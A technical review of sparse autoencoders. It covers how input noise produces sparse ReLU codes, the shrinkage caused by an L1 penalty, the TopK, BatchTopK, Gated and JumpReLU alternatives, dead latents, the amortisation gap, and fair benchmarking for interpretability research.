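Their explanation concerns the first-order term of the expansion, which the formula above omits. This term is the noise vector multiplied by the gradient of the loss. It averages to zero over all possible noise vectors, but not over the few drawn at each training step. They tested this explanation by training an autoencoder on the clean loss plus this term alone, and the active fraction again fell as the noise variance rose. The first-order term can therefore produce sparsity by itself. The test does not show why a term that averages to zero lowers offsets more than it raises them, or how much it contributes to sparsity in ordinary denoising.

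The results depended on whether the length of the weight vectors was fixed. Without this constraint, the contractive and marginalised autoencoders followed different trends on the two datasets, because a stronger penalty also changes the weight lengths, which alter the gradient of the reconstruction loss. With actual noise, the ReLU code never went below about 10% active latents without the constraint, but with it reached about 5% before the number of dead latents began to rise.

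### One ReLU latent under noise

When Bricken and colleagues trained networks with the sensitivity penalty instead of noise, the codes did not become sparse. This gave them another reason to distrust the small-noise formula, so they calculated the effect of the noise directly.

The noise vector $\epsilon$ reaches latent $j$ as a single random number, $w_j\cdot\epsilon$, which is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\|w_j\|$. Let $\eta_j$ be the resulting change in the latent after the ReLU, and let $e = x - r(x)$ be the error that the network makes on the clean input. Because the decoder is linear, the expected loss for one input is exactly

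$$\|e\|^2 - 2\sum_j (e\cdot w'_j)\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j] + \sum_j \|w'_j\|^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j^2] + \sum_{j\neq k}(w'_j\cdot w'_k)\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j\eta_k]$$

The table gives the first two averages for a latent whose noise has standard deviation 1.

| Clean pre-activation | Average change $\mathbb{E}[\eta_j]$ | Average squared change $\mathbb{E}[\eta_j^2]$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| −1 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
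| 0 | 0.399 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.758 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.960 |

Far above the threshold, upward and downward changes cancel on average. Far below it, the latent almost always stays at zero. Near the threshold, the ReLU cuts off some or all of the downward changes but none of the upward ones, so the average change is positive. The squared change depends mainly on whether the latent is on. (For an inactive latent, Bricken and colleagues' formula squares the whole noise value instead of the part that exceeds the threshold. This overstates the cost but does not affect their conclusion that being on costs more than being off.)

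From the three noise terms they derived three pressures on the code.

An active latent well above the threshold adds an error of about $\sigma^2\|w_j\|^2\|w'_j\|^2$, while one well below it adds almost none. Activating a latent therefore lowers the total error only if it improves the reconstruction by more than this amount. The added error barely depends on how strongly the latent is active, so it acts more like a fixed penalty for each active latent than a penalty on activation size.

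Input noise also favours latents that switch on by a wide margin, because a latent that stays near the threshold shifts the output upwards while carrying little information. A latent can get this margin from a negative offset and a weight vector that points along a direction in which the data vary a lot. Its pre-activation is then well below zero for most inputs and far above it for a few. Larger encoder weights do not help, since they amplify the noise as much as the signal. This pressure is less certain than the first. The squared change caused by noise is larger at a pre-activation of 2 than at 0, which favours staying close to the threshold, and an upward shift can even reduce the error if the clean reconstruction is too low along that latent's decoder direction.

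Input noise favours latents that use different parts of the input. All latents receive the same noise vector, so latents with similar encoder weights have similar errors. Suppose the decoder averages two active latents that measure the same property. Averaging doesn't reduce the noise if their encoder weights are identical, but it halves the squared error if the weights are perpendicular, because the noise in the two latents is then independent. This pressure applies only to latents whose decoder directions overlap, because otherwise $w'_j\cdot w'_k$ is zero.

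The calculation also suggests a simpler answer to the ReLU puzzle. Suppose a latent is active and the network reconstructs the clean input perfectly. If noise raises the latent, the output overshoots and the gradient lowers the offset, while if noise reduces the latent without turning it off, the gradient raises the offset. But if noise turns the latent off, the offset receives no gradient because the latent no longer affects the output. Averaged over all possible noise vectors, the gradient therefore lowers the offset. The small-noise expansion misses this effect because it treats each input separately, and small enough noise never moves a given input across the threshold.

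### Ten thousand latents on CIFAR-10

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 10,000 ReLU latents on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Some autoencoders received each image's 3,072 raw pixel values, while others received a 256-dimensional embedding, a summary of the image computed by a network already trained on a larger set of photographs.

On the embeddings, more noise produced sparser codes, with almost no variation between three random starts. Within each network, the number of active latents became nearly the same for every image, because the offsets all converged to one negative value and the encoder's weight vectors all converged to the same length. Replacing the 10,000 offsets with a single shared one barely changed sparsity or performance. None of the latents had died at this stage.

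Networks with a lot of noise took longer to become sparse. Noise makes the inputs larger, so the weights have to shrink before the slowly falling offsets can turn many latents off. Consistent with this, networks that started with smaller weights became sparse sooner.

When trained on raw pixels, the encoder learned many weight vectors that resembled short, oriented edges, like the basis functions that Olshausen and Field found with an explicit sparseness penalty. Others had a centre-surround pattern, a spot with a contrasting ring, similar to the responses of cells in the retina. These patterns began to appear at a noise level of $\sigma=0.1$ and were clearest between 0.3 and 1.5.

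The comparison with biology is based on visual inspection. Bricken and colleagues also had trouble measuring specialisation, because the random-looking weights of a noise-free network scored as more distinct than the edge-like ones on simple statistics such as the cosine similarity between weight vectors. They did confirm that the latents' errors on noisy copies of the same images were less correlated in networks trained with more noise.

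The networks stayed sparse after the noise was removed. After 800 passes through the data, the researchers gradually reduced the noise to zero over the next 800, and the fraction of active latents hardly changed. Reconstruction was as good as in networks that had never received noise. At noise levels of 0.8 and above, some latents died as the noise decreased, but too few to explain all of the sparsity.

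In a separate test, networks of the same kind learned to classify the images instead of reconstructing them. Without noise, 66% of the hidden units were active and validation accuracy was 93.4%. Early noise of 0.1 lowered the active fraction to 55%, and noise of 0.3 lowered it to 45%. Accuracy rose to 94.3% in both cases.

The relation between noise and sparsity also held on MNIST and two other image datasets, with 100 to 100,000 latents, and with Laplace and salt-and-pepper noise.

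### When noise does not produce a sparse code

Whether noise makes codes sparse depends largely on the activation function. The ReLU and two similar functions, the GELU and ELU, generally gave sparse codes, whereas the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent generally did not. Training with noise pushes latents toward the flat parts of the activation function, where changes in the input have little effect. A ReLU is flat only where the latent is off, but a sigmoid is also flat where the latent is fully on.

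Results for sigmoid networks are mixed. Bricken and colleagues' sigmoid network became sparser with noise on raw pixels, though less so than their ReLU network and without edge-like weights, and it stayed fully dense on the embeddings. Arpit and colleagues had found that sparsity increased steadily with noise in sigmoid networks on both of their datasets. Different cutoffs may explain part of the disagreement. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so researchers have to choose a value below which a latent counts as inactive. Arpit and colleagues chose 0.1, while Bricken and colleagues used 0.0001 for the dense result on the embeddings.

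The optimiser also affects sparsity. With plain stochastic gradient descent on the embeddings, a large enough batch or a low enough learning rate left about half of the latents active, the same fraction as at the start of training. These networks reached the same training loss as the sparse ones, so good denoising of this dataset does not require a sparse code. Bricken and colleagues suggested that averaging the gradient over many examples cancels out the noise. But averaging removes only the random fluctuations in the gradient, while the noise terms in the expected loss remain at any batch size. Random fluctuations therefore seem to contribute to the sparsity, as Arpit and colleagues' test of the first-order term also indicated. They cannot be the whole cause, because on raw pixels the code became sparse even with all 50,000 images in one batch and a low learning rate, and the sparse code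 had a lower loss than the alternatives.

Training for much longer with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, caused latents to die. In one run with 1,000 latents on the embeddings, almost none were dead when the loss and the active fraction levelled off, but about 92% died later, with no change in the loss. Bricken and colleagues attributed the deaths to Adam's running averages of past gradients, which keep changing the weights of a latent that has been inactive for some time. Fewer latents died with larger batches.

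### Transformers and convolutional networks

Bricken and colleagues also trained a small three-layer GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text. They added noise to the input of each layer's block of neurons, removed it after 200,000 steps and continued training to 1.7 million steps. The table shows the fraction of neurons that were active at the end.

| Early noise $\sigma$ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Validation accuracy |
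|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 43.7% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 42.0% |

A noise level of 3 made the layers about two to eight times sparser without worsening next-word prediction, and it produced no dead neurons. Only the highest noise level noticeably reduced accuracy.

AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, fared much worse. After training that began with noise on its input pixels, it still classified every training image correctly, but its validation accuracy fell from 82% to around 62%. Even the weakest noise, 0.5, caused this drop. The network appeared sparse because many of its neurons had died. A different optimiser kept the neurons alive but did not restore the accuracy. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the convolutional layers were responsible but did not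 establish the cause.

When noise was added only in front of a deeper layer in a classifier with three fully connected layers, the earlier layers learned to produce much larger activations, which made the noise small by comparison. The network can't do this with input noise on a fixed dataset, because it can't make the inputs larger.

### Later evidence on flatness and sparsity

Networks can also become sparse without added noise. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* that Bricken and colleagues added noise by hand, whereas ordinary transformers already have sparse activations after standard training. They looked for the cause in flat minima, solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent tend to drive training towards such solutions.

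For ReLU networks, they proved that the average number of active neurons equals a measure of flatness divided by a second quantity. That quantity is the average, over active neurons, of the squared length of the block's input times the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron. This identity shows what to measure, but it doesn't explain why networks become sparse. In image-classifying transformers, both quantities rose during training, but the denominator rose faster, so activations became sparser. Late in training on the larger of the two datasets, they became less sparse again.

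To separate flatness from inactivity, Peng and colleagues designed activation functions whose output on the flat stretch is not zero. In most of the deeper blocks, at least 70% of neurons ended up on the flat stretch, so most of their outputs were not zero. The experiment included a modification that strengthens the random fluctuations, so it may exaggerate the effect. It still supports the explanation for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which is that training favours insensitive neurons, and an insensitive ReLU neuron outputs zero.

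Large modern denoisers also have sparse codes. *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (2025) examines a network trained only to remove noise from photographs. The network's middle block represents each image with a small subset of active channels, and images with similar active channels tend to have similar content. Transformers become sparse without input noise, so this result alone does not show that the noise caused the sparsity.

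### Noise compared with an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty and input noise both lead to a negative offset inside the ReLU. If the dictionary directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the best non-negative code under an L1 penalty is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x - c)$, where the constant $c$ depends on $\lambda$. The shared negative offset in Bricken and colleagues' noisy networks plays the same role.

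The L1 penalty grows with the size of each latent, which causes shrinkage. A network can also lower the penalty by rescaling its weights, so Bricken and colleagues had to fix the weight lengths to get edge-like weights with it. Input noise produced such weights without this constraint. Noise also shrinks the reconstruction, but this shrinkage reduces the expected error, while the shrinkage from L1 is a side effect of the penalty.

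Bricken and colleagues compared noise directly with an L1 penalty and a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest latents, using Adam to train autoencoders with 10,000 latents on CIFAR-10 pixels. With all three methods, sparser codes reconstructed the images less well and had more dead latents. Dead latents accounted for most of the sparsity under the top-$K$ rule, but for only part of it under noise and L1. The L1 codes contained edges and textures but no centre-surround patterns. Bricken and colleagues suggested that noise favours these patterns because they cover a smaller part of the image and so pick up less noise.

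They said that noise, unlike L1, produces sparsity without killing latents. That holds early in training, but the dead latents in this comparison and in the long Adam runs show that it does not hold in general. The evidence that noise makes latents easier to interpret is also tentative. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) cites these experiments as evidence that noise can improve interpretability separately from an L1 penalty, but the experiments assessed the latents only by how their weights looked.

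## What sparsity penalties do to codes and reconstructions

An L1 penalty sets small latents to zero, which makes the code sparse, but it also makes the remaining latents too small, which harms the reconstruction. Most newer sparse autoencoder designs try to keep the sparsity and avoid the shrinkage.

### One latent under an L1 penalty

Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and let $a$ be the size of the input along that direction. Without a penalty, the best value for the latent is $a$ itself. With an L1 penalty and $z \ge 0$, training minimises

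$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The derivative with respect to $z$ is $-2(a-z)+\lambda$, which is zero at $z = a-\lambda/2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, this value is negative, so the best allowed value is 0.

With $\lambda = 0.6$, an input of $a=2$ gives $z=1.7$. The accurate value, $z=2$, has a penalty of 1.2 and no squared error. At $z=1.7$, the penalty is 1.02 and the squared error is 0.09, for a lower total of 1.11. Any input below 0.3 gives $z=0$.

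Setting small values to zero is often useful because overlapping features can give a latent a weak positive signal when its own feature is absent, and the threshold removes that signal. Shrinkage has no such benefit, and it subtracts 0.3 from every value that survives, which is 15% of a value of 2 but 60% of a value of 0.5. A ReLU encoder can't easily separate the two effects, because lowering its offset by 0.3 raises the threshold and reduces every latent that stays active by 0.3.

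Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found this bias in autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model. The reconstructions were systematically too small, and the bias grew as $\lambda$ rose. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for it by fixing a trained decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the latent values that best reconstructed each activation. In autoencoders trained with L1, the search raised the values on average.

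### Avoiding the penalty by rescaling

The calculation above depends on the decoder direction having length 1. If its length is $n$, the latent contributes $nz$ to the reconstruction, and minimising $(a-nz)^2+\lambda z$ gives

$$nz = a - \frac{\lambda}{2n}$$

At $n=10$, the threshold and the shrinkage both fall from 0.3 to 0.03. A network can therefore avoid the penalty by enlarging its decoder weights and shrinking its codes to match. If nothing limits $n$, the penalty eventually has no effect, and the code need not be sparse.

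The usual solution is to fix every decoder direction at length 1 during training. Another is to include the length in the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i \|w'_i\|$$

The contribution $nz$ is then $a-\lambda/2$ for any $n$, so rescaling gains nothing. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, call this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty and credit it to Conerly and colleagues. A third option is to penalise the squared decoder weights as well, which introduces a second constant to tune.

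These conventions also affect how to read a code. A latent value of 3 adds a vector of length 3 to the reconstruction if the decoder direction has length 1, but a vector of length 30 if it has length 10. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), asks researchers to record how they normalised the decoder.

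### Limits per latent and limits per input

An older penalty, familiar from lecture notes such as Ng's *Sparse autoencoder* (2011), acts on each latent's average over the whole dataset. It assumes sigmoid latents, which lie between 0 and 1. Let $q_j$ be the average value of latent $j$ over the training inputs, and let $t$ be a small target. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities, summed over the latents:

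$$\sum_j \left[t \log\frac{t}{q_j} + (1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-q_j}\right]$$

Course slides by Bunescu use a target average activation of 0.05, while slides from IIT Madras suggest 0.005. At 0.05, a latent that averages 0.2 adds 0.094 to the KL penalty. A latent that averages 0.01 adds 0.041, and the penalty grows without limit as the average approaches zero. Unlike L1, the KL penalty therefore discourages dead latents.

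If latents are nearly always close to 0 or 1, a latent's average activation is roughly the fraction of inputs on which it fires. But penalizing that average doesn't limit how many latents fire together. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on 5% of inputs. An average of 50 fire per input, but all 1,000 could fire on the same 5% of inputs and none on the rest.

TopK instead keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero, so no input can have more than $k$ active latents. It doesn't limit how often each latent fires across inputs. With $k = 50$ and 1,000 latents, the same 50 could fire on every input while the other 950 never fire. Makhzani and Frey proposed the design in 2013, and Gao and colleagues used it for an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on activations from GPT-4.

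### Cutoffs that leave large values unchanged

TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so it needs no penalty to make the code sparse. Its loss is only the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the surviving latents below the values that reconstruct the input best. When Gao and colleagues repeated their search for better latent values on TopK autoencoders, the values did not rise on average.

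BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders also use a cutoff, but the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The following example has two inputs and four latents, with perpendicular decoder directions of length 1. The numbers in the column headings are the latent values that would reconstruct each input perfectly.

| Rule | Code for (2.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | Code for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | Total squared error |
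|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, $\lambda=0.6$ | (1.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.42 |
| TopK, $k=2$ | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0.27 |
| BatchTopK, $k=2$ | (2.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0, 0) | 0.06 |
| Gated or JumpReLU, cutoff 0.3 | (2.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0, 0) | 0.06 |

L0 is 2 in every row. L1 selects the same latents as the last two rules, and its extra error comes entirely from shrinkage. TopK leaves the values unchanged but has to drop the 0.5 from the first input and keep the 0.2 in the second.

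Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this rigidity by limiting active latents per batch instead of per input. In a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest latent values, regardless of which inputs they come from. *Priors in Time* (2025) uses constrained optimisation to describe the difference: TopK applies a separate penalty on activity to each input, while BatchTopK applies a common penalty to the whole batch. In one of Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders, the number of active latents per input ranged from 1 to more than 80. The lowest counts were mostly for the token that marks the start of each text, whose activation carries little information.

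A drawback is that the code for one input depends on which other inputs are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed cutoff after training and estimate it by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses a fixed cutoff after training.

Gated autoencoders split the encoder's work in two. A gate decides which latents are active, and a separate calculation sets their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the values down. Both parts use the same encoder directions, with different scales and offsets, so together they are equivalent to one encoder with a JumpReLU activation function:

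$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_i$ is the latent's pre-activation and $\theta_i$ is its own learned threshold. A JumpReLU autoencoder uses this function directly and replaces L1 with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, regardless of its size. For a single latent with a unit direction, switching it off adds $a^2$ to the squared error and removes $\lambda$ from the penalty. The best code is therefore $z=a$ when $a^2>\lambda$ and $z=0$ otherwise. With $\lambda=0.09$, the cutoff is 0.3, as in the table, and an input of 2 stays at 2.

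### Training through a hard cutoff

TopK and BatchTopK treat the selection of latents as fixed during backpropagation, so only the selected latents receive gradients. This is enough because training only has to reduce the reconstruction error.

The gate in a Gated autoencoder is a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent could not train it directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations. They also add a loss for reconstructing the input from those values, which trains the gate to detect useful directions. Because the penalty shrinks the values, this second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the shrinkage from distorting the dictionary. Results were worse when the second reconstruction also updated the decoder. The extra reconstruction increases the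 compute per training step by about 50%.

JumpReLU has a similar problem with its thresholds. Moving $\theta_i$ slightly changes nothing for a given input unless it crosses that input's pre-activation. But the loss averaged over all inputs does change, because some inputs lie right at the threshold. Let $\Delta_i$ be the increase in squared error from switching latent $i$ off, and let $p_i$ be the density of its pre-activations. Then

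$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \mid a_i=\theta_i] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

Raising the threshold reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$ for each input that drops below it, but increases the reconstruction error by $\Delta_i$. Gradient descent raises the threshold as long as the reduction in penalty is larger than the increase in error.

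A finite batch rarely contains a pre-activation exactly at the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from pre-activations within a narrow window around it. Narrowing the window reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer examples fall inside. They replace the true derivative of the jump with an artificial one that is nonzero only inside the window, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds, so the reconstruction error alone trains the encoder and decoder weights.

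### Reconstruction at the same L0

The evidence that these designs improve on L1 is strong. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared Gated autoencoders with L1-trained ones on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, giving the L1 autoencoders 50% more latents to equalise training compute. At many of the places they tested in the models, the Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity.

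Most of this gain didn't come from correcting shrinkage. When they froze the directions of an L1-trained autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each latent, the shrinkage disappeared, but the reconstruction improved only a little. The L1 penalty had apparently also led the network to worse encoder or decoder directions. Gao and colleagues' search for better latent values likewise closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK. They also report that training with a weak L1 penalty and then setting small latents to zero sometimes reconstructs better than training with a strong penalty to reach the same L0.

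The ranking among the newer designs is much less clear:

- With 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found TopK clearly better than L1 and about as good as Gated. At an L0 of 128, its lead over L1 grew with the number of latents.
- In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B better than Gated did, and as well as or slightly better than TopK. These autoencoders had about 131,000 latents.
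- Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better than both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, with $k$ at 16, 32 and 64. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three settings, but it preserved the language model's predictions better only at 16.

In each case, the researchers who proposed a design found that it did at least as well as its rivals on their main measure. The studies also used different language models and training recipes. Bussmann and colleagues add that matching L0 is difficult with JumpReLU, because researchers can only find the $\lambda$ that produces a given L0 by trial and error. *Jumping Ahead* proposes penalizing the squared relative distance from a target L0 instead. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the Qwen3 models with L0 targets of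 80 and 160.

Another weakness of TopK, found by Gao and colleagues, is that the autoencoder adapts to the $k$ used in training. Keeping slightly more latents after training improves the reconstruction, but keeping many more makes it substantially worse. Training on the sum of two losses, one with $k$ latents and one with $4k$, fixes this but slightly worsens reconstruction at $k$.

### Dead latents

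A dead latent, one that is off for every input, receives no gradient from the reconstruction, so it tends to stay off. This wastes computation and leaves fewer latents to describe the data. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They also cite an autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

The early remedy was resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. Gao and colleagues relied on two other measures:

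1. They start training with the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes.
2. They add an auxiliary loss. From the dead latents, it selects those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512, and trains them to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave behind.

The auxiliary loss gives dead latents a gradient and directs them to parts of the activations the dictionary doesn't yet cover. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the auxiliary loss to autoencoder-like models that span several layers. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss to latents that are underused but not yet dead.

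The form of the penalty and the type of autoencoder also affect how many latents are dead. In *Jumping Ahead*, Gated autoencoders no longer needed resampling of dead latents once the penalty included the lengths of the decoder vectors, and JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents without special treatment.

Percentages of dead latents are hard to compare across studies because studies define "dead" differently. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the language model Mistral. A latent for a rare feature could be dead under one definition but not another.

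### One pass through an encoder, or a search for each input

Even with the right dictionary, the encoder may not find the right code, because it computes each code in a single step, whereas sparse coding runs a separate search for each input. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap, because learning a shared rule spreads the computation of the search over all inputs.

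In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that some gap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. This holds even if a search could recover every code exactly. The red, green and blue features from the earlier example, at equal angles in two dimensions, show why. Suppose the red latent is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$.

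- To give the right value whenever red appears with green, $w$ must have a dot product of 1 with the red direction and 0 with the green one.
- To give the right value whenever red appears with blue, its dot product with the blue direction must also be 0.
- But the three directions add up to the zero vector, so the three dot products must add up to 0, and $1+0+0$ does not.

If the encoder uses the red, green and blue directions as its weights, it correctly outputs 1 for red when red alone is active at 1. When red and green are both at 1, it outputs only 0.5 for each. Doubling the weights would correct the second case, but the output for red alone would then be 2. A search can find the correct code in both cases because, with at most two features active, each point has only one possible code.

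The theorem covers all codes up to a given number of active features. It doesn't establish how large the gap is for the activations that occur in a language model, and it doesn't rule out good recovery on more restricted data.

One way to narrow the gap is to keep the trained decoder and replace the encoder with a search, though each new code then takes longer to compute. Another is to give the encoder more layers. In tests on synthetic data, O'Neill and colleagues inferred the true codes substantially better by using more powerful methods, with little extra computation. On GPT-2 activations, a multilayer encoder also produced more interpretable latents than the standard one.

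A smaller gap means a better solution to the sparse coding problem, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even the codes from a perfect search may not be the features a researcher is looking for. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats the sparse autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding, which means the autoencoder inherits the assumptions of sparse coding even when its encoder works well.

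### A stochastic encoder

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, proposed a more radical change, in which noise in the code takes over the role of the sparsity penalty. They started from the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each latent and then draws the latent at random from that Gaussian. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss contains a KL divergence from a standard Gaussian, which for each latent equals

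$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2\right)$$

The variational autoencoder's KL penalty is unrelated to the older penalty on average activity. It is zero when $\mu_i=0$ and $\sigma_i=1$, which makes the latent pure noise. Transmitting a precise value requires a small $\sigma_i$, and the penalty rises as $\sigma_i$ falls below 1. The total loss is therefore lowest when the model transmits only the latents that the reconstruction needs.

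In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the unneeded latents send noise to the decoder, which has to give them zero weight. Once it does so, those latents are useless for every input, so all inputs end up sharing the same active latents. Lu and colleagues' model, VAEase, multiplies each latent by a gate before decoding:

$$\tilde z_i = (1-\sigma_i)\,z_i$$

A latent with $\sigma_i=1$ now reaches the decoder as exactly 0, while one with $\sigma_i$ near 0 passes through almost unchanged. Different inputs can therefore use different latents, as in a sparse autoencoder.

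The main claimed advantages of VAEase are that it has no $\lambda$ or $k$ to tune and that training is less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum. To support the second claim, Lu and colleagues analysed a simplified model with one data point and fixed, perpendicular decoder directions. In this model, VAEase has a single minimum apart from sign changes, whereas a sparse autoencoder can have $2^d$. They also proved that, for data on several manifolds, the best VAEase solution uses as many latents on each manifold as the manifold has dimensions, given enough latents and a decoder noise variance approaching zero. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds this solution.

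On synthetic data from three 4-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents, compared with 10, 11 and 8 for L1 and 10, 10 and 7 for TopK. TopK's counts exceed its limit of four latents per input because it used different latents for different inputs from the same subspace, and this measure counts them all. The next table shows results on real data, with the average number of active latents in brackets.

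| Data | L1 error | TopK error | VAEase error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4 (19.1) | 10.1 (16.0) | 9.71 (16.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | 8.69 (19.0) | 8.11 (15.0) | 8.39 (12.4) |
| Activations of a Pythia language model | 46.2 (38.2) | 45.1 (30.0) | 39.5 (22.5) |
| Text embeddings of Yelp reviews | 0.224 (61.9) | 0.217 (30.0) | 0.187 (16.7) |

On language data, VAEase had both the lowest error and the fewest active latents. But the comparison did not include Gated, JumpReLU or BatchTopK autoencoders, the strongest alternatives at the time. Lu and colleagues also did not examine whether the latents were interpretable, which they considered out of scope.

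### The trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity

Lowering $\lambda$ or raising $k$ improves the reconstruction but activates more latents, so each design has a curve of reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active latents per input. Researchers usually call one design better than another if its error is lower at every L0.

A better curve does not show that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with $k=1$ by giving each activation its own latent. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table, so two passages of Korean text would activate two unrelated latents, and the code would not show what the passages have in common.

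The objective can also favour the wrong latents in less extreme cases. Absorption, for example, uses one fewer active latent without any loss in reconstruction. On synthetic data, an unsuitable $k$ can sharply reduce the number of true features an autoencoder recovers.

Different measures of reconstruction quality can respond differently to the same change in sparsity. On Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the share of variance the autoencoders explained. But when the reconstructions replaced the original activations, the language model's predictions were generally more accurate at the higher L0.

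Human ratings show only a loose connection between reconstruction quality and interpretability. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues asked raters to score the interpretability of 342 latents from 0 to 2 without knowing which design each came from. Gated latents scored only 0.13 higher than L1 latents (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), despite the large difference in reconstruction. In *Jumping Ahead*, raters judged JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents about equally interpretable across 405 further ratings.

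## How changes in reconstructions and latent geometry are measured

Corruption and sparsity penalties can change an autoencoder's output, code and dictionary, and no single metric measures all three. For example, an autoencoder may reconstruct well even though many of its latents are duplicates, and two autoencoders with the same L0 may have learned quite different dictionaries.

### Designing a fair comparison

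Researchers can separate the effects of noise and a sparsity penalty by training four versions of one autoencoder: with neither, with noise only, with a penalty only, and with both. Suppose that 50%, 20%, 10% and 8% of their latents, respectively, are active on an average input. Noise then lowers the active fraction by 30 percentage points without a penalty but by only 2 points with one, so a study that compared only the two penalised versions would miss most of the effect of noise.

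When measuring the effect of corruption or a sparsity penalty, everything else should stay the same. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on the same data in the same order, then compared them with eight tests.

Many test scores depend strongly on L0, the number of active latents, so noise can seem to improve an autoencoder just by changing L0. To control for this, researchers can adjust $\lambda$ until the versions with and without noise have the same L0, or match their reconstruction error on clean inputs and compare their L0. Without a sparsity penalty, L0 is a result of training, so it should be reported as a finding.

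A match at one L0 may not hold at others, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend training at several values between 20 and 200. L0 should be measured after training is complete. In *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, settings chosen in pilot runs for a common sparsity range gave different values after full training. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoided this problem by automatically adjusting the penalty during training until L0 reached its target.

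Scores can also vary between training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. In this design, the first latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones. On several tests, a different variant scored highest with each seed, so the winner in a single-seed study would have depended on chance.

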